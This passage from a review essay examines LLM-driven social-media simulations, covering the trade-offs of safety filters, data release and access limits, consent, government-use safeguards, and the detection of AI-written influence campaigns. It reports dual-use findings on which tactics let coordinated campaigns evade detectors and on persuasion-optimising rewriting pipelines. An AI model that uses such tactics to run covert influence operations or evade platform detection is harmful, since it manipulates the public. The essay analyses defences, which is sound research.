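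Together with Nudo and colleagues' results, this shows that relaxing content controls does not simply make a simulation more realistic, because it can correct one error and introduce another. Models with their safety training intact became more toxic than real people when given real tweets, while an uncensored model wrote comments that were too polite.

### What each way of handling harmful content costs

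Researchers have several options, and each gives up something different.

**Keeping the raw data but releasing none of it.** This preserves the full range of real behaviour inside the project, at the price of making the results hard to check. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger chose this approach. They withheld their dataset and the models they had fitted to users, published only aggregate statistics, and accepted that this hinders replication. (Another passage of their paper promises the data after acceptance, so the policy isn't entirely consistent.)

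Münker and colleagues considered using invented personas to protect privacy, but argue that these can't establish realism on their own. Researchers have to compare them with real people, and if the two match closely, the invented users are again close copies of real ones. Privacy and provable realism therefore conflict even when no post is abusive. The argument applies most strongly to imitations of individuals, because researchers studying average opinion can check their results against totals that identify nobody.

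Paraphrasing a post or masking parts of it can hide who wrote it and remove slurs, but it may also remove whatever made people react. *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* provides some evidence on how much paraphrasing matters. It changed the last message a simulated Reddit user saw and measured the user's attitude on a scale from −1 to 1. Paraphrasing that message changed the average attitude by only −0.007, while adding new arguments changed it by 0.080.

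Careful paraphrase may preserve the direction of simulated opinion, but the test concerned ordinary rewording, and the main discussions were about AI models such as Claude and DeepSeek. Turning "you're a paid liar" into "I question your motives" also softens the accusation. A paraphrased dataset would therefore be a poor basis for studying how abuse spreads or drives people away, even if it gave the right average opinion.

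**Representing opinions as numbers** is the simplest way to avoid generating harmful text, and GASim's results suggest that it can work for opinion curves. It also makes privacy easier to protect, because a score reveals much less than a sentence. But researchers can't then use the ordinary agents to test a moderation filter, a fact-check or a change of wording. Scoring errors are also harder to find, particularly if the researchers have deleted the original posts.

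Running an uncensored model locally avoids refusals, but it leaves researchers with a model that will write abuse on request and a large store of its output. The Voat study shows that they still have to calibrate the personas and check each type of post separately. The risk and extra work are hard to justify for a study that needs only an average opinion.

It matters whether a filter acts during the simulation or when the results leave it. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 200 pairs of Reddit-style discussions. The first agent to reply was hostile in one discussion of each pair and constructive in the other. The later agents had no instructions to be hostile. In some versions they read a running summary of the discussion, as agents in many simulators do, because the full text would be too long.

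Agents that read summaries of the hostile discussions wrote more toxic replies, even though a toxicity detector rated every summary as safe. A summary might drop the insults but still show that people were fighting. When agents had only the summary, Wang and colleagues' measure of this hidden effect was 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overall effect was small, with toxicity rising by 0.012 on average across all the later messages in a discussion.

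When agents also saw the message they were answering, the hidden effect was 0.140. Rewriting toxic summaries reduced it to 0.086, while rewriting toxic posts before the software summarised them reduced it to 0.0006. Wang and colleagues conclude that a filter has to act before the summary. Their comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of timing, since the earlier filter also cleaned the message each agent was answering.

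They wanted this influence to disappear because they were trying to make AI agents safer, but someone simulating harassment may want to measure it. A filter placed before the summary would remove the effect under study. A filter that cleaned only the visible posts could be more confusing, because agents might react angrily to a provocation that no longer appears in the record.

Filtering at export avoids both problems. The simulation runs with its full content, and the researchers remove or mask harmful posts only in what they release. They could still publish each post's toxicity score, time and place in the thread, which would let others check many of the statistics. But outsiders could not check whether the classifier had scored the missing posts correctly, and the researchers would still have to store and sometimes read the abuse.

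A team can find out how much a control reduces a simulation's realism by running the simulation with and without it and comparing both versions with real data. If a filter changes the opinion curve by less than the curve varies from run to run, there is little reason to remove the filter for that question. The same filter might still ruin a study of who leaves the forum after an insult, so the team would need to repeat the comparison for each outcome it wants to report.

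## Controls on release, access and use

Isolation and content filters apply while a simulation is running. Afterwards, its developers decide who gets the code, the data and the simulated people, and anyone who sees the results decides how to use them. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed controls at each of these points. Most of these controls work only if someone can identify the user, which is a serious weakness against a covert operator.

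### What researchers release

*Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* rules out releasing "any component optimized for persuasion beyond the auditing pipeline itself". That exception is large, because the pipeline both rewrites messages and measures how far they shift a simulated user's attitude to a product. The paper links to public code and prints the prompts in an appendix. One prompt asks a language model to add arguments that encourage a more positive view, and others produce a meme. On a scale from −1 to 1, the memes raised simulated support by 0.088 on average, slightly more than the added arguments did, but they also backfired more often.

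Someone who wanted to misuse the work would only have to repeat these steps and keep the highest-scoring message. The policy therefore withholds little beyond a finished tool that automates this. The average shifts were small and the users were simulated, which probably limits the harm more than the release policy does.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis released the labels, settings and detector code from their study of Telegram campaigns, but withheld the campaign texts and the prompts that produced them. An operator could write similar prompts in minutes. Knowing which tactics defeat the detectors would help an operator more, and the paper reports those in full. Antonakaki and Ioannidis argue that these tactics were already public and that their benchmark gives attackers no new capability. That is fair for rewording, but their measurements also show how quiet a campaign has to be to avoid detection.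 Withholding the texts also prevents researchers from testing new text-based detectors on the original campaigns.

Orlando and colleagues were more open, publishing their code and an online dashboard that shows the simulated network as it forms, along with the agents' posts and their reasons for boosting one another. They write in their ethics statement that the work emphasises aggregate patterns over "actionable prescriptions for real-world campaigns". The paper nevertheless lists the five strategies its operators settled on, which anyone could follow. Real campaigns already use similar tactics, so the list probably gives little extra help to anyone planning one.

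*IO Factory* announces no release of code or data, and it has no ethics section or misuse policy. Its developers hope it will become "shared research infrastructure" but don't say who would qualify for access. Olejnik writes in *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation* that the system described there can pursue any change in a population that researchers can represent and measure, and that it works with several families of open-weight models.

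A skilled imitator could start from the published campaign phases and opinion formula and the public OASIS simulator. Olejnik describes months of designing, running and analysing campaigns, so having the missing code would save an imitator a lot of work. Without the code, outsiders also cannot check the results or use the simulator to test a defence.

### The argument over openness

Published materials let readers find mistakes. For example, outsiders know that Orlando and colleagues' prompts included instructions to coordinate only because the team described the prompts. Defenders also need working code to check whether a detector or moderation rule performs as its developers report.

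Supporters of openness can add that serious misusers don't need anyone to release a simulator, because they can combine public simulation software with an open-weight model. This argument is strong for a government or a company like GoLaxy, but weaker for people with less skill. Suppose ten groups want to rehearse a campaign and only two could build a simulator themselves. A public release that lets eight of them run one quadruples the number of users, even though it makes no difference to the two most capable groups. The six new users would still need accounts, an audience and a simulator whose predictions were worth following.

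The balance also depends on which part of its project a team releases. A simulated feed is ordinary software that many programmers could write. A model already trained to persuade, or a set of detailed profiles of real people, takes more work to produce and is useful immediately. Developers can share the software and require other researchers to apply for access to the model or the profiles.

### Restricted access to simulated individuals

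*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known example of this arrangement. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions, producing transcripts averaging about 6,500 words. To simulate one of these people, the software puts that person's whole transcript into a prompt and tells a language model to answer as they would.

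Participants took the same survey twice, two weeks apart, and gave the same answers 81 per cent of the time. The agents matched a participant's answers 69 per cent of the time. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the paper's main result, that the agents reproduced participants' answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants did themselves.

Park and colleagues set up two levels of access to their agents. Anyone could see aggregated answers to a fixed set of tasks. Researchers who wanted to see individual answers or set their own tasks had to go through a review. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reported that the team was not releasing the agents to the public and that applicants had to give strict assurances.

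This division makes sense as a safeguard against message testing. Open access would let a campaigner try any slogan on all 1,052 agents, whereas aggregated answers to old questions don't show how people would respond to a new one. The division also protects the participants' privacy, because each agent's prompt contains a life story and someone asking the right questions might get the model to repeat parts of it.

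The review can't keep the method secret, because it is simple and the paper describes it. An operator could pay for new interviews, which could be shorter than two hours. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80 per cent of each transcript, the agents were still 79 per cent as accurate as the people were at repeating their own answers. Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 71 per cent.

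The interviews may help even less in predicting persuasion. Across five experiments, the interview-based agents' predicted effects correlated at 0.98 with the human results, compared with 0.93 for the demographic agents. However, one experiment had an effect about ten times as large as any other, so almost any method that predicted this large effect would have had a high correlation. Both kinds of agent overestimated all five effects. On this evidence, restricting access does more to protect the people interviewed than to stop propagandists from testing messages on simulated audiences.

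### Consent of the people imitated

Joon Sung Park, the paper's lead author, told Stanford HAI that an agent is a new kind of self-portrait. He compared it to genomic data and said the person it represents should own and control it. If developers followed this principle, people could presumably withdraw their agents or forbid their use in political work.

People whose public posts become personas usually have no such choice. Orlando and colleagues based their simulated ordinary users on real Twitter accounts, but they state in their ethics statement that the study relied "exclusively on simulated agents and synthetic data" and involved no human subjects or personally identifiable information. Although the simulation's output was synthetic, the preferences and affiliations used to build it came from people who, as far as the paper indicates, were not asked for permission.

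*Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* simulated 851 anonymised Reddit users. Anonymising users lowers the risk of exposing them but is no substitute for permission.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis faced a different problem because they imitated public Telegram broadcast channels. They stored nothing about subscribers, and they don't release simulated text under the real channels' names. If they did, readers might mistake an invented post for one a news outlet had published.

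Even full consent from everyone imitated would not protect the people a campaign targets. Park and colleagues chose their 1,052 participants to represent the US population, so a campaigner could test a message on agents based on them and then use it on millions of people who never agreed to take part.

### Conditions on official use

Luo and colleagues set three preconditions for this wider group when using simulations in government policy. Officials should not treat simulations of marginalised populations as neutral technical findings, simulate a population without its participation, or simulate without accountability.

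The precondition about marginalised populations is there because records of how a group behaved may themselves be the product of discriminatory policies, a problem that more data can't fix. A simulation of how immigrants react to raids, for example, would learn from data shaped by past enforcement. Luo and colleagues want simulations of marginalised populations to have no significant role in a decision unless the developers have checked the results against what the community itself reports, gathered calibration data together with its members, and disclosed which differences within the group the model can't capture.

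Participation has to start before anyone builds the model. Affected people would help choose the scenarios, the assumptions about behaviour and the outcomes to measure. Later they would receive the results in plain language and could formally contest them. Luo and colleagues think that asking a community to comment on a finished simulation is not enough.

For accountability, the official record would name whoever commissioned the simulation, selected its scenarios and validated it. The commissioning body would not be allowed to control the validation, and affected people would have a way to challenge the simulation's use. Luo and colleagues connect this to US discrimination law, under which a challenge needs a decision that people can trace to an identifiable actor. Tracing the decision is harder when an agency says "the model recommended it".

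They also call on developers to publish "simulation development and deployment reports". A report would explain who built the simulation, whom they consulted, how they validated it and who should interpret the output. It would also describe past uses of the simulation, including failures, and the developers would update the report with each new use.

These rules could restrain a government that has to justify its decisions in public. For example, immigrants would probably refuse to help design a simulation for planning deportations, so under these rules an agency could not cite one as evidence. The agency could still run the simulation privately and present the resulting strategy as its own judgment. The rules would restrain a covert influence operation even less, because it never submits its plans to a public process.

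Luo and colleagues argue that even voluntary guidelines can be effective, because governments will adopt these tools slowly and the community working on them is small. That seems plausible for developers and officials who want each other's trust, but propagandists have no reason to seek that trust. Careful reports on which groups a simulator predicts well could even help propagandists choose which simulator to copy.

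A participation requirement would also be hard to meet in defensive research, since members of a troll network are unlikely to help design a simulation of themselves. This is not an objection to Luo and colleagues' proposal, because they wrote their preconditions for policymaking. But a funder that applied the same rules to every social simulation would need an exception for defensive research.

### Model providers and the law

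A company that hosts a language model can enforce rules on people who would ignore a researcher's request. For this reason, Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda Factories*, expects serious operators to avoid hosted models. Some still use them, including the Russian and Iranian operators that OpenAI caught in 2026.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers manipulation more directly. Companies that sign it agree to assess harmful manipulation as one of four major risks from their most powerful models, and to reduce it where necessary. The other three are cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

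Few simulators run on models powerful enough for this part of the code. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model belongs in the most powerful category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Llama 3.1 8B, which writes the posts in GASim, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Its training therefore took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, about a fourteenth of the threshold. A model with 31 billion parameters, the size that *IO Factory* used, would cross the threshold only if it were trained on about 54 trillion tokens. The code's duties also fall on the company that provides a model, so someone who downloads one and builds a simulator has no obligations under the code.

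The leading AI companies' policies on persuasion and manipulation differed in 2025. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for. OpenAI removed persuasion from the equivalent list in its Preparedness Framework and relied on usage rules and investigations instead. Anthropic set no threshold for persuasion in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but its usage policy prohibited influence operations.

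A company can close an account under its usage policy, but it has no practical control over an open-weight model on someone else's computer. The last good opportunity to control such a model is before its release. Schroeder and colleagues want leading AI companies to submit their models to standardised tests of persuasiveness, and a company could use the results to decide whether to publish a model's weights. Such tests would come too late for the models that simulators already use.

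### Detecting AI-written campaigns

A platform can act against a campaign whichever model or simulator its operator used, because the posts have to appear in public. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) tests a way to find small campaigns written by AI. Grimme used GPT to write messages, mixed them into real streams of posts and compared several detectors on individual messages. The best detector used RoBERTa, an older language model that researchers often adapt to classify text. The method then combines the detector's results by user, period and topic, and it recovered clear campaign patterns in the synthetic tests.

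Combining results across posts helps because a judgment about one short post is unreliable. If a detector flags 80 per cent of AI-written posts and 10 per cent of human ones, an account with 20 AI-written posts would collect about 16 flags, compared with about 2 for an account with 20 human-written posts. An operator could respond by spreading the 20 AI-written posts across 20 accounts. The platform would then have to notice that the flagged posts shared a topic or appeared around the same time.

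Grimme also applied the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. This is weaker evidence than the synthetic tests, because nobody knows which of the real posts belonged to a campaign. Some people use AI to polish sincere posts, and a detector of AI-written text can't distinguish these from propaganda.

False alarms are a serious problem when campaigns are rare. Against the campaign that was hardest to detect, Antonakaki and Ioannidis' best detector caught 80 per cent of members and wrongly flagged 17 per cent of everyone else. At those rates, a platform with a million accounts, 1,000 of them in a campaign, would flag 800 campaign accounts and about 170,000 others. Fewer than one flagged account in 200 would be part of the campaign. Against more conspicuous campaigns, their detector wrongly flagged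 at most 0.3 per cent of real channels. At that rate, about one flagged account in five would be part of the campaign, which human reviewers could manage.

The choice of detector can also determine which political community the mistakes affect. The detector that compares meanings flagged no Israeli channels in that hardest test. One that compares wording flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5 per cent) during the war between Israel and Iran, but only 8 per cent of Palestinian and Arab channels. Eight channels is a small sample, but a platform that checked only its overall error rate could miss such a difference. Antonakaki and Ioannidis recommend reporting errors separately for each community and having people review the results.

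### Making manipulation more expensive

Schroeder and colleagues accept that attackers will adapt to any detector, so they aim to make campaigns more expensive and easier to discover. They want platforms to scan continuously for suspicious coordination, under public audit. The scans would check whether accounts act independently, not whether their posts are true, so platforms would not have to settle political arguments.

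They doubt that platforms will do this voluntarily, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. They also worry that a government could use a badly written law to punish platforms it dislikes. As a compromise, they propose enforcing the rules commercially, for example by removing noncompliant platforms from advertising markets or app stores.

Users would get optional "AI shields" that label or hide posts likely to come from a swarm. Swarms could attack this system too, by reporting real people who oppose them as fake. Schroeder and colleagues also recommend testing detectors on simulated swarms, but developers would have to deal with a problem found in TeleTwin, where every detector failed because the simulated users were so alike.

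Another group of proposals would make accounts harder to fake. Platforms could require cryptographic proof that a person is behind an account while still letting that person post anonymously, repeat the check periodically and charge a symbolic fee. At a dollar a month each, the 10,000 accounts that IntelEye bought would cost $10,000 a month to keep. A government could easily afford this, but a small operator might not be able to. Identity checks can also harm honest users, because millions of people lack identity documents and dissidents may be in danger if a platform knows who they are.

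Schroeder and colleagues also propose cutting the income from manipulation by denying advertising revenue to content that swarms spread and giving fake engagement less weight in rankings. This would hurt the companies that sell influence, though a state doesn't need its propaganda to make money. They also propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would share evidence and publish verified reports of incidents. Regulators could then act on evidence that no single platform controlled.

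The most controversial proposal is to let clearly labelled AI agents answer an influence campaign with accurate information. Schroeder and colleagues call this perhaps the most perilous countermeasure, because a government could use such agents to drown out its critics. They would allow it only with independent oversight and public criteria for what counts as manipulation.

Identity checks fail when the people posting are real, because the platform has no fake accounts to find. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", in which an app sends thousands of supporters an instruction, along with a message that AI has written in each person's style. The supporters post these messages from their verified accounts, so the messages look like independent opinions. One such product, LogiVote, has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.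 Someone planning such a campaign could use a simulator to choose the instruction.

Kunst and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act and Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts, both depend on a distinction between humans and bots that these campaigns evade. They would regulate the companies that organise the posting as political action committees, which must disclose their finances under US law. They also propose giving researchers access to platform data and setting international standards that penalise platforms for amplifying coordinated synthetic content.

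Disclosure rules could also cover companies that sell synthetic audiences to political campaigns, because a regulator could inspect their customers and contracts. The rules would not reach a foreign government that runs its own simulator. Kunst and colleagues acknowledge a similar imbalance in their own proposals, since democracies are the most capable of regulating these campaigns but also the most constrained by law, while non-democratic actors face no comparable accountability.
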